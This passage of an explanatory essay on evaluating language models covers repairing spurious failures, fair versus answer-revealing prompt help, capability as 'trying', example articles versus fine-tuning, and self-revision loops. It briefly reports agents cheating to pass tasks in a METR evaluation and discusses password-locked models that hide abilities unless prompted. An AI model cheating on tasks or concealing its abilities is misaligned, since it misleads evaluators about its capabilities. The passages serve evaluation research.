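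METR describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three classes are natural groups. In its project overview, METR hopes a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month. It also warns there that misclassified failures can make the final estimate too low or too high.

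### What is a repair worth?

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 60. A reviewer classifies the 40 failures as 23 spurious, 9 tradeoff and 8 real. If the evaluator counts every spurious failure as a success, the score rises to 83. But some of those 23 runs would probably have failed even without the obstacle. For example, a model whose instructions were cut off might still have made a mistake with the full instructions.

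A better estimate uses the 77 runs that did not fail for spurious reasons. The agent succeeded on 60 of them, or 77.9%. If the 23 repaired runs succeed at the same rate, they add about 18 successes:

60 + 23 × (60 / 77) ≈ 78

This calculation assumes that spurious failures are equally common on easy and hard tasks. They may be more common on hard tasks, which tend to take longer and so give the software more time to crash. Suppose that 50 of the 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard, and that all 23 spurious failures occurred on hard ones. If the agent succeeded on 46 of the easy tasks and 14 of the 27 unaffected hard ones, about 14/27 of the repaired runs should succeed. That would add about 12 successes, for a score of 72. If the spurious failures had occurred mainly on easy tasks, the estimate of 78 would be too low.

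METR tried some repairs itself in a 2024 test of GPT-4o. Reviewers identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs and classified 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. METR then chose ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. The researchers rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one did not have this fault, and let the agent continue. Only four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the six that still failed, the agent got stuck repeating itself.

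At that success rate, the 23 repairs in the invented example would add only 9 points, for a score of 69. But with only ten runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would put the score between 63 and 77. METR also chose the runs because they contained one kind of mistake, and the loops that followed might be fixable too. The result is still a good reason not to count every repaired run as a success.

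How the evaluator treats tradeoff failures also matters. If the evaluator decides in advance to patch them, 32 runs need repair and 68 do not. The agent completed 60 of those 68.

| Treatment of the failures | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No repairs | 60 |
| Repair spurious failures; 4 in 10 repaired runs succeed | 69 |
| Repair spurious failures; repaired runs succeed as often as the rest | 78 |
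| Count spurious failures as successes | 83 |
| Repair spurious and tradeoff failures; repaired runs succeed as often as the rest | 88 |
| Count spurious and tradeoff failures as successes | 92 |

All six scores come from the same 100 runs of the same model. A reader who sees only "88 after elicitation" can't tell how much of the increase came from fixing bugs and how much from patches that suit one kind of task.

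Reviewers who look only for unfair failures miss successes that the model didn't earn. In a November 2025 evaluation, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR examined failed runs and found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent lacked. Removing the seven tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had looked only at failures.

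METR also searched for cheating in that evaluation and marked 14 apparent successes as failures. This lowered the estimate from roughly 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, a change at least as large as the correction for faulty tasks. Both changes were small compared with the measurement's uncertainty range of 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators have less freedom to overturn successes than failures. They may alter and rerun a task after a suspicious success only if the agent or the task has a clear bug, or if people now find the task much easier than they originally did. METR wants to prevent a developer from making a dangerous model look weak by dismissing its successes as spurious. A company selling a writing assistant has the opposite incentive, so its customers should look harder at the failures it excused.

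The share of failures that count as spurious depends heavily on the definition. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail, classified 95.0% of 940 failures as substantive and 3.1% as harness artifacts. Even so, a manual check of 20 of its test environments found six with a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. METR's figure for GPT-4o was much higher, at 51%, but its category also includes habits such as giving up early, which repairing the harness might not fix.

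### Four questions about a fix

METR's classes work well for crashes and bad habits, but an evaluator who wants to add something to the prompt needs a way to judge the addition. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines assistance as a change in a system's input that improves its performance within a fixed budget of work, or reduces the work needed, without changing what the system has stored. This definition separates help supplied in the input from what the system already contains, but it doesn't separate fair help from unfair help. Restoring the end of a truncated prompt and pasting in the answer would both count as assistance.

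Four questions make it easier to tell removing an obstacle from helping. Does the addition carry information about this task's answer? Would it be useful in almost every task? Could someone without skill in the subject supply it? Would any competent user include it? METR's signs of a spurious failure suggest the second and third questions, and the fourth comes from the purpose of the evaluation.

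| Addition | Part of this task's answer? | Serves almost every task? | Needs no skill in the subject? | Any competent user would include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check your work" | No | Mostly | Yes | Many would |
| Audience and standard | No | Yes, with details changed | Usually | Yes |
| General grading criteria | No | For that kind of work | Usually | Some would |
| Criteria written for this article | Often | No | No | No |
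| An expert's outline | Yes | No | No | No |
| Correction of a factual error | Yes | No | Rarely | Only after checking the facts |

"Answer" here has to mean the part of the work that the test is supposed to measure. The six sources in the flood assignment contain most of the facts a good article needs, but supplying them is fair because the assignment tests writing from sources. If it tested research skill, supplying them would give away much of the answer.

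The question about skill has to concern someone who hasn't seen an answer key, since anyone can copy from one. Who counts as a competent user depends on the purpose of the evaluation, as does the range of permitted set-ups.

#### "Check your work"

A standing instruction to check the answer usually counts as a repair. METR treats it as a spurious failure when an agent submits unchecked work despite having tokens to spare, and suggests telling the agent how much of its budget remains. The instruction to check can become a tradeoff if the agent checks so much that it never finishes. METR (2026), a note on agent scaffolds, mentions a similar general instruction, encouragement not to give up early, which the note's author thought might improve the agents moderately.

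The same reminder becomes help if the evaluator sends it only after a wrong answer, because it then reveals that the answer was wrong. A model that guesses on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right. If it is wrong and receives the reminder, it can rule out its first choice and guess among the other three, which adds 0.75 × 1/3, or another 25 percentage points. Its expected score doubles to 50% without any increase in knowledge. To avoid this, the evaluator should send the reminder after every answer or include it in the original prompt.

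Reruns can create a similar problem. A rerun after a crash gives the model the attempt it missed, but if a reviewer mistakes a real failure for a spurious one, the model gets two attempts while other models get one.

#### Audience, standard and grading criteria

If the prompt states the audience and the house style, the model knows what the judges expect. The details would differ for a legal brief, but almost every writing task needs this information, and a competent client would provide it. METR classes ambiguous instructions as a bug in the task, at least when the agent interprets them reasonably and scores badly. Khedar and colleagues' undefined labels caused a similar problem.

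A description of the audience can still give away part of the answer. If the evaluator adds that readers will want to know why the upstream dam opened its gates too late, the model no longer has to notice that the dam matters. An editor may well write such a note, but then the article reflects the editor's judgement as well as the model's.

Grading criteria vary in the same way. Some are part of the standard, such as "every claim has a source" and "the opening summarises the article", and the evaluator could show them to every model before every article. Others contain part of the answer, such as "explains that the dam operators received the forecast nine hours late". A criterion such as "discusses the management of the dam" falls between the two, because it contains no facts but shows the model what to look for. If choosing what to cover is part of the skill being tested, the evaluator should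 show that criterion only to the judges.

#### Outlines and corrections

When a model drafts from a worked outline, it matters who wrote the outline. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper about what systems learn and what they receive from outside, distinguishes outside resources that supply a finished result from those that preserve something the model produced and those that carry out part of the reasoning. If the model writes the outline and the scaffold keeps it available during drafting, the model has still done the planning, but if an expert writes it, the expert has.

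*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests removing a support to test what it contributes. It describes a hypothetical system that retrieves facts with 80% accuracy while they remain in its context, but with only 20% accuracy a day later without that context. On this view, the support has inflated the score instead of extending a genuine ability. But a sharp fall isn't enough to show this because, as *Map Users and Mapmakers* points out, a model may fail without its memory because it needs the memory to use an ability, even if the ability doesn't come from the memory. Similarly, removing the sources from the flood assignment would ruin the article, even though the ability to write it doesn't come from the sources.

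A more informative experiment varies the content of the help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this to diagnose models that handle images as well as text. It divides a task into steps and measures success on a later step when the model is given no earlier results, correct ones, or deliberately wrong ones.

An evaluator could do the same with outlines. Suppose judges accept 50% of a model's articles when it plans them itself, 80% when it follows a sound outline, and 30% when it follows an outline that gives the wrong cause for the flood. The 80% rate measures how well the model drafts from a good plan, and the 50% rate how well it plans and drafts. The fall to 30% suggests that the model often follows a faulty plan even when its sources contradict it.

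A correction from a person counts as help when it supplies a fact or fixes an argument. For example, "The dam opened on Tuesday, not Monday" gives the model a correct answer that it didn't produce. Telling the model that its reply stopped mid-sentence is a repair, because it requires no knowledge of the subject and would be useful on any task. Comments that identify a weakness without saying how to fix it fall between the two.

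### What would the model do if it tried?

If a model writes a good article under one prompt and a bad one under another, can it write good articles? In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it tried. Philosophers have long applied this idea to people, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* cites the definition.

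Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners make a simpler assumption, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably in at least one set-up. They object that a model can produce the right output without doing the task. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A reply of 57 is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Their own definition also requires a set-up in which the model succeeds, but it counts only outputs best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying", without claiming that a model has intentions or a will.

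An evaluator can test whether a model is trying by changing the input. If the model is adding, its output should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". Under the prompt that requires the answer 57, the output stays at 57 even when the numbers change, so the evaluator discards it. In the full procedure, the evaluator repeats this over many questions and several set-ups, then calculates the success rate among the remaining outputs.

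An ordinary benchmark score combines how often a model tries with how well it does when it tries. If a model never succeeds without trying, then:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

A model that attempts 60% of the tasks and succeeds on 90% of its attempts will score 54%. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt can make a model more likely to try a task by showing it what the task is, while chain-of-thought prompting makes its attempts more likely to succeed. They also think that training models to refuse harmful requests mostly makes them less likely to try and leaves the underlying ability intact. This fits METR's decision to treat ethical refusals as spurious when it evaluates how dangerous a model is.

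The same reasoning supports fitting the prompt to each model. An evaluator could abuse that freedom by putting the answer in one model's prompt. Harding and Sharadin reply that if a model merely repeats the prompt, it isn't trying to do the task, so its success doesn't count.

That reply works when the prompt contains the whole answer, but less well when it gives only part of it. A model that turns an expert's outline into an article is trying to write an article. Its output changes if the evaluator supplies sources about another river, and its main points stay the same if the request is slightly reworded. It would therefore pass a reasonable test of trying, even though the expert chose everything the article covers. The evaluator would have to test planning separately, for instance by putting a mistake in the outline and seeing whether the model follows the outline or the sources.

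The test needs some adaptation for articles, because two drafts will differ in wording even when the prompt is identical. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some abilities, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant. An evaluator could compare the drafts' facts and structure and ignore their wording.

#### When trying needs coaching

A well-known objection to this kind of definition concerns a nervous dancer who can dance but becomes so anxious when she tries that she flails about. Similarly, a model might write stiff, empty paragraphs when asked for "an encyclopedia article", but a clear and accurate account when asked to explain to a colleague what the sources establish. If the evaluator finds and uses the second request, has the evaluator removed an obstacle or taught the model to write?

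Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment that would handle the case of the dancer: someone can do a task if trying some other action available to them would typically lead them to do it. On this view, asking the model to explain the sources to a colleague reveals an ability it already had. Taken literally, though, the amendment would also count a model as able to write a good article if it would typically produce one by copying a finished article from the prompt. An evaluator who accepts the amendment therefore still has to check whether the coaching contains the answer.

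Another difficult case is a model with such thorough safety training that no prompt gets it to try. Harding and Sharadin say that we would want to call the ability gone, even though the model might still succeed if it tried. Evaluators can't easily tell such a model from one that would comply after a little more work. METR suggests testing an evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform worse unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure recovers the hidden ability without the password, that is some evidence that it would find other suppressed abilities.

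Coaching can contain a lot of skill without containing any answers. Suppose experienced editors compiled a forty-page manual on writing encyclopedia articles, and the model received it with every assignment. The manual would contain no facts about the flood, but someone without writing skill couldn't have produced it. Harding and Sharadin treat prompts as background conditions, so a model that writes well with the manual may count as capable of writing well. Under the definition in *From Grind to Grasp*, the manual is assistance, because it changes the input but not what the model has stored. Both descriptions are consistent with the same results. A publisher that owns the manual should include it in the test, while a reviewer who advises the general public should leave it out or also report the score without it.

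The evaluator could instead fine-tune the model on articles that follow the manual. Harding and Sharadin would call the result a different model, but they think its performance is still relevant to the original. If the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, good performance afterwards is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. Good articles after fifty examples would then be stronger evidence that the model already had the ability than good articles after fifty thousand.

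## Can example articles make a model write better?

An editor without a forty-page writing manual can still give the model a few good articles and ask for another like them. An exemplar is a good finished piece of work, such as a published article, that the evaluator puts in the prompt for the model to imitate. Researchers call a prompt with a few examples "few-shot" and a prompt with none "zero-shot".

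Example articles can give a model information that instructions often leave out. Suppose the evaluator adds three published articles, one about an earthquake and two about storms, to the flood assignment. The articles show the house style that the judges will apply: about 800 words, a short summary at the start, a neutral tone and a source for nearly every claim.

Example articles are much less useful for deciding what matters about this particular flood. If all three open with the number of deaths, the model may do the same, even if nobody died and people remember the flood because operators opened a dam's gates too late. The examples contain no facts about the river, and they show an editor's decisions without the reasons. The editor of the earthquake article may have left out the cost of the damage because the sources disagreed about it, but a reader of the finished article can't see that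 anything is missing.

### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

Exemplars in a prompt leave the model itself unchanged. They are simply more text for it to take into account when it writes, and their influence ends with the exchange. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In symbols, let θ be the weights, x the assignment, y the article and e₁ to eₖ the exemplars. A prompted model draws its article from

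p_θ(y | e₁, …, eₖ, x)

Fine-tuning adjusts θ until the example texts become more probable as replies to their own assignments. The new model, with weights θ′, then draws from

p_θ′(y | x)

and needs no exemplars in the prompt. It can also learn from far more text than a prompt can hold.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tried both methods on literary prose. They picked 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and hired 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. Each assignment described the content of a real passage by one author and asked for a new version of up to 450 words in that author's style. It included 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the style. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human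 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same prompt.

For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors on the list and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, and trained the copy to produce the passage from the description. They left out the passage that the human writers had to recreate. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average.

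Readers then saw a human passage and a machine passage with the same content, without being told which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate test, they also saw the original and chose the version closer to it in style. The 28 writers were the expert readers but never judged their own work. The other readers were 516 members of the public with college degrees.

### What the readers preferred

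The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability p, the odds of that choice are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

A value of 1 means no preference. Squaring makes the ratios look more dramatic than the underlying choices. In the table below, the shares for fine-tuning come from the study, and those for prompting are estimates from the formula.

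| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Chose the machine | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

When the prompt included 20 excerpts, experts clearly preferred the human writers' work to the models'. General readers had no significant preference on style and somewhat preferred the models' writing on quality. Fine-tuning the models led the experts to prefer their writing, though only modestly on quality. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' odds ratio on quality is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the models' writing between 52% and 63% of the time.

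Chakrabarty and Dhillon report a stronger preference against the prompted models, with experts choosing the human passage in 82.7% of cases. But they count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which tends to magnify a preference. If three readers independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

The readers in the first version of the study were the 28 experts and 131 general readers. The later version raised the number of general readers to 516 and had 19 or 21 of them judge each pair, compared with five in the companion paper. The companion paper reports that general readers consistently preferred the machines' writing, but the larger group did not consistently prefer the style of prompted models. The number of experts remained 28.

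General readers also agreed little with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among experts. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay readers mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while experts discussed voice, imagery and sentence structure. To judge whether example articles have worked, an evaluator therefore has to decide whose standard the model's articles should meet.

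### Was it the fine-tuning?

In the experiment, prompted models lost to people who had the same 20 excerpts. The models were never tested without the excerpts, so we can't tell whether the excerpts made their writing better, worse or neither.

The choice of models also complicates the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. The prompted passages came from three models, but the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o, because it was the only one of the three that customers could fine-tune through its developer's interface. An average that includes Claude and Gemini may not be the right baseline for GPT-4o. The fine-tuned passages also covered only 30 of the 50 authors, and the researchers paired a single passage for each author with all three human versions. An unusually good or bad passage could therefore decide the result for that author.

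In the rare cases when a fine-tuned passage left out required content or repeated the original word for word, Chakrabarty and colleagues generated a new one. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages. They describe no such clean-up for the prompted passages, so the editing, as well as the training, may have led readers to judge the fine-tuned passages more favorably.

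The choice of authors can't explain the whole improvement, because the comparison also holds author by author. Readers preferred the machine's writing more often after fine-tuning for 29 of the same 30 authors on style and for 24 on quality, with median gains of 34 and 13 percentage points respectively. But these results pool both groups of readers, and general readers outnumbered experts by six or seven to one on each pair, so the figures are weak evidence about the experts.

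Fine-tuning may have helped partly by removing the models' stylistic habits. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those with high detection scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that association. After fine-tuning, the share explained by clichés was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The twenty excerpts of prize-winning prose in the prompt were evidently not enough to change the models' usual style.

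Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text had almost no relation to readers' preferences, even though the researchers used 22 books by Haruki Murakami and Tony Tulathimutte had published only two. But even two books contain far more text than 20 excerpts, so the study doesn't show whether a much longer prompt would have worked as well as training.

### A few samples from ordinary writers

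Most people who want a model to write like them have only a few emails or posts to offer. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Catch Me If You Can?* with texts by 400 ordinary writers. They gave models a summary of a real text and had them write the text in its author's style, either from the summary alone or with five other samples of the author's writing. They then used programs trained on the authors' real texts to attribute each result to an author.

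For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the right author appeared among the program's top five guesses this often:

| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples | Author's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Reddit posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The samples helped in every kind of writing, but the models remained far from the real authors on blogs and Reddit. The high scores for news are misleading because the program named the right journalist 88% of the time even when the model had seen none of that journalist's work. This is probably because journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject. Only the gain from the first column to the second can count as evidence of imitation, and for news it is less than 5 points.

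Increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly improved the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the assignment made the author harder to recognise. Averaged over three models, the rate of correct identification fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples from one narrow topic show less of a person's stylistic range.

These measures are all automatic, and no human judged the texts. They also measure likeness rather than quality, so a perfect imitation of a rambling blog would score well despite its rambling. The study supports the claim that a few samples bring a model closer to someone's style, but a publisher would still have to find out whether the articles are any better.

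### An editor's own test

Mike Masnick of the technology news site Techdirt describes an informal test of that kind in *How Close Can AI Get To Writing A Techdirt Post?* He gave a model ten of his favourite posts from the site and a guide to his own style that he had compiled with help from several language models. (Epoch AI also supplied past posts when it tested models on writing its newsletter.) Masnick added a court ruling, the site's earlier stories about the judge, and a long prompt explaining the angle he wanted. He had already published his own post on the ruling, so he could compare the model's version with it.

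He thought the draft was "not bad" and far better than typical ChatGPT output, but he disliked its clichéd ending. He still preferred his own version and expected that editing the draft for publication would use up any time saved. He admits he is a biased judge. He doesn't name the model, but the post appeared in early 2026, after the experiments on literary style.

The draft also included a joke line naming the "department" a story comes from and a set of topic tags, both standard on the site, though Masnick hadn't asked for either. The model had picked up the format very well from the samples. But Masnick supplied the angle when he told the model to centre the article on the judge's strong language and point out how weak the remedy was. By the standard applied earlier to outlines, that is an editor's judgement about this particular article, so the draft is poor evidence that the model could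 have found the angle itself.

When Masnick asked for a critique of the draft, the model criticised the ending too. It also noted that the draft didn't mention that even the plaintiffs' lawyers couldn't say how many of the 137 people concerned were still in Venezuela. The model could not have learned from ten sample posts to include that fact. But it had the ruling and found the fact when asked to look for faults, so the omission from the first draft doesn't show that it couldn't recognise the fact's importance. Masnick did wonder whether the model was criticising only because he had asked it to.

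### When examples lower the score

The effect of examples is easier to measure in subjects with right answers. For years, testers have put worked solutions before mathematics problems, partly to get the model to reason step by step. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues tested whether this still works on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026). They used three open models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and drew the worked examples at random from the benchmark's training problems.

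Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of the problems when it received only the question. With worked examples from the benchmark, it scored at most 74.2%, whether it received one example or sixteen. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, improved with examples, from 67.3% with only the question to as much as 80.3%. But adding "Let's think step by step" instead of examples raised its score to 81.4%, so the examples seem to have done little more than get it to reason.

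Pushkin and colleagues think that examples guide a model but also distract it, because it has to adapt to someone else's style while solving the problem. When they gave Mathstral its own solutions as examples, it scored between 81.6% and 83.6%, almost as high as with no examples. The unfamiliar style, rather than the extra text, seems to have caused most of the drop in score.

Unreadable answers were a problem here too. Qwen2.5-7B learned very little about the answer format from one worked example. It scored 3.0% when a program searched its reply for the format used in the example, and 86.9% when the researchers had it restate its final answer as a number.

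Stronger models may make less use of worked solutions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples did not improve the mathematical reasoning of several recent open models and mainly brought their output into the expected format. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users not to give examples to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, because they have been shown to lower its performance on complex tasks. The paper states this in one line without figures, so the size of the loss is unclear.

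The warning doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which used altered versions of elementary school problems, a single example raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 3.1% to 9.4% and that of OpenAI's o1 from 13.8% to 30.0%.

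A plausible explanation is that examples, like the label definitions in Khedar and colleagues' test, help when they supply information the model lacks. A model can learn roughly where the boundary between four and five stars lies from thirty labelled reviews, but a mathematics model learns nothing new about arithmetic from a worked sum. If so, example articles should help a model match the house style, which is arbitrary in the same way as the star ratings, more than they help it reason about the causes of a flood.

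### Copied habits, borrowed facts and narrower answers

Copying Masnick's department line was harmless because he wanted a post for his own site, but the same kind of copying can spoil an article. If the example articles all end with a paragraph on "lasting impact", the model may write one for an event that had none. A judge who knows the house style may even give the article a higher score for that paragraph, although it makes the article worse.

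Borrowed content is harder to spot. A model that has just read about one storm might carry its cause or damage figures into an article about another, where they would look like any other false statement. The model might also copy good sentences from the examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying and found little overlap between the AI-generated passages and the originals. An evaluator who uses published articles as examples should also check for copying, and make sure that none of the articles covers the subject of the test.

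Exemplars can also narrow the range of what a model tries. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's report on the model of that name, argues that training a model to follow human reasoning limits its performance to what the human examples can offer and keeps it from finding better methods. The developer therefore trained a first version mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and its average score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This result comes from training on problems with checkable answers, so it only loosely supports the same idea for articles. But three exemplars with the same structure could well discourage a model from finding a better structure.

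A simple way to look for all of these effects is to run the same assignment with two different sets of example articles and compare the drafts. Length and tone may reasonably change with the set. If the stated cause of the flood changes too, the model is taking content from the examples.

### What a failure with exemplars shows

GPT-4o wrote literary prose to an expert's standard after fine-tuning, but a tester who had seen only the prompted passages could have concluded that models of its generation couldn't. Fine-tuning the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give, about $78 of that went on training, enough for roughly 3 million tokens, which is tiny next to the original training of a large model. By Harding and Sharadin's reasoning, success after so little extra training is indirect evidence that much of the ability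 was already there.

The experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning only brought out an ability the model already had, because the fine-tuned copies also learned from the books. An author's complete works contain vocabulary, rhythms and themes that 20 excerpts can't cover. The passages were also short and came with a detailed description of what to say, so neither the failure nor the success is much evidence of how well a model can plan a long article.

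A failure with exemplars does show that this model, with these examples and this prompt, fell short of these judges' standard, which is what a publisher who can't fine-tune a model needs to know. Anyone measuring the model's underlying ability should also run the assignment without exemplars, since well-meant examples lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points. Evaluations should therefore permit exemplars as an additional set-up and keep the plain prompt.

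Another reason for caution is that the controlled experiments on style used models from 2024 and early 2025. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling assistant, describes newly released models as apparently improving at creative writing. In a blind quiz published by the *New York Times* in March 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine-written passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The quiz compared machine writing with human writing, so it can't show whether example articles help. A newer model may have fewer faults for good examples to correct, or may be better at learning from them. An evaluator can test this fairly easily by having the same judges compare articles written with and without examples.

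## Do rounds of revision make the work better?

The model that drafted a post for Masnick left out an important fact from the court ruling, then noticed the omission when he asked for a critique. An evaluator can build on this with a revision loop, in which the model writes a draft, a critic comments on it, the model rewrites it in response, and a stopping rule determines whether there is another round. In self-revision, the model is its own critic. In guided revision, the criticism comes from a person, a checklist or a test, such as a program that counts words. A second model can also act as the critic.

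A round helps only if the critic finds real faults, the model fixes them correctly, and the rewrite doesn't add as many new ones. Suppose a draft has D faults. The critic finds a share d of them, the model fixes a share f of those, and the rewrite introduces n new ones. The next draft then has this many faults:

D′ = D × (1 − d × f) + n

Suppose the flood article starts with ten faults, the critic finds half of them, the model fixes 80% of those, and each rewrite adds one new fault. The number of faults falls to 7, then 5.2, then 4.1. It never falls below 2.5, because at that point each round adds as many faults as it removes. If the critic finds only a tenth of the faults, the first round removes 0.8 and adds 1, so the article slowly gets worse. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same model can improve an article a lot with one critic and make it worse with another.

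### Why two early studies disagreed

Two papers from 2023 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about self-revision. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model commented on its own output and rewrote it up to four times, with the earlier drafts and comments still in the prompt. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. One task was to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised the share of concepts that ChatGPT included from 44% to 67%. Averaged over the three models, the first three rounds of revision on this task added about 11, 6 and 3 points.

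Some of the largest gains are easy to misread. For replies in a conversation, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. GPT-4 judged its own original and revised replies head to head, and the two figures are the share of votes each won. A slightly better reply can win as often as a much better one, so the scores don't measure how much the replies improved.

In mathematics, self-revision added at most 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to notice its mistakes. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was "everything looks good". When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gains exceeded 5 points.

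*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions with right answers. Earlier researchers had reported large gains on such questions, but they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without the key. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

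| Model and test | First answer | Revision stopped by the answer key | Revision without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key helps in the same way as a reminder to check that arrives only after a wrong answer. Without it, the models spoiled more answers than they repaired. If p is the accuracy before a round, b the share of right answers that the model spoils and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs, the accuracy afterwards is

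p′ = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

At 95.5% accuracy, GPT-4 would have to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to break even. Revising its answers therefore does little to improve a model that is already good at a task.

The wording of the request for criticism may explain part of the drop in accuracy. One prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which presumes there are some. But GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90.0% even after two rounds with a neutral prompt, which stated that the answer could be correct or incorrect.

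Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in the test with the 20 to 30 concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use all of them, and only the feedback made this clear. When they added the requirement to the first prompt, a version of GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and self-revision then lowered its score to 75.1%. The apparent gain from revision had come from stating the requirement in the feedback. Later work has tested *Self-Refine*'s method more strictly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses only generic feedback prompts when comparing it with a newer method, on the grounds that task-specific ones can artificially inflate performance.

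A revision loop also calls the model several times, so a fair test compares it with another method that uses the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per problem, it reached 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote among nine independent answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and found that a model revising its own answers gained almost nothing after the first. It recommends using the computing power for independent attempts or outside checks instead.

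The two 2023 papers agree more than their titles suggest. Neither found a worthwhile gain in mathematics without outside help. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may improve the style or safety of a text, because it can judge those better than its own reasoning. Writing an article takes both kinds of judgment. A model may well notice that its opening is too long, yet approve a paragraph that gives the wrong reason for the flood.

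### A checklist as the critic

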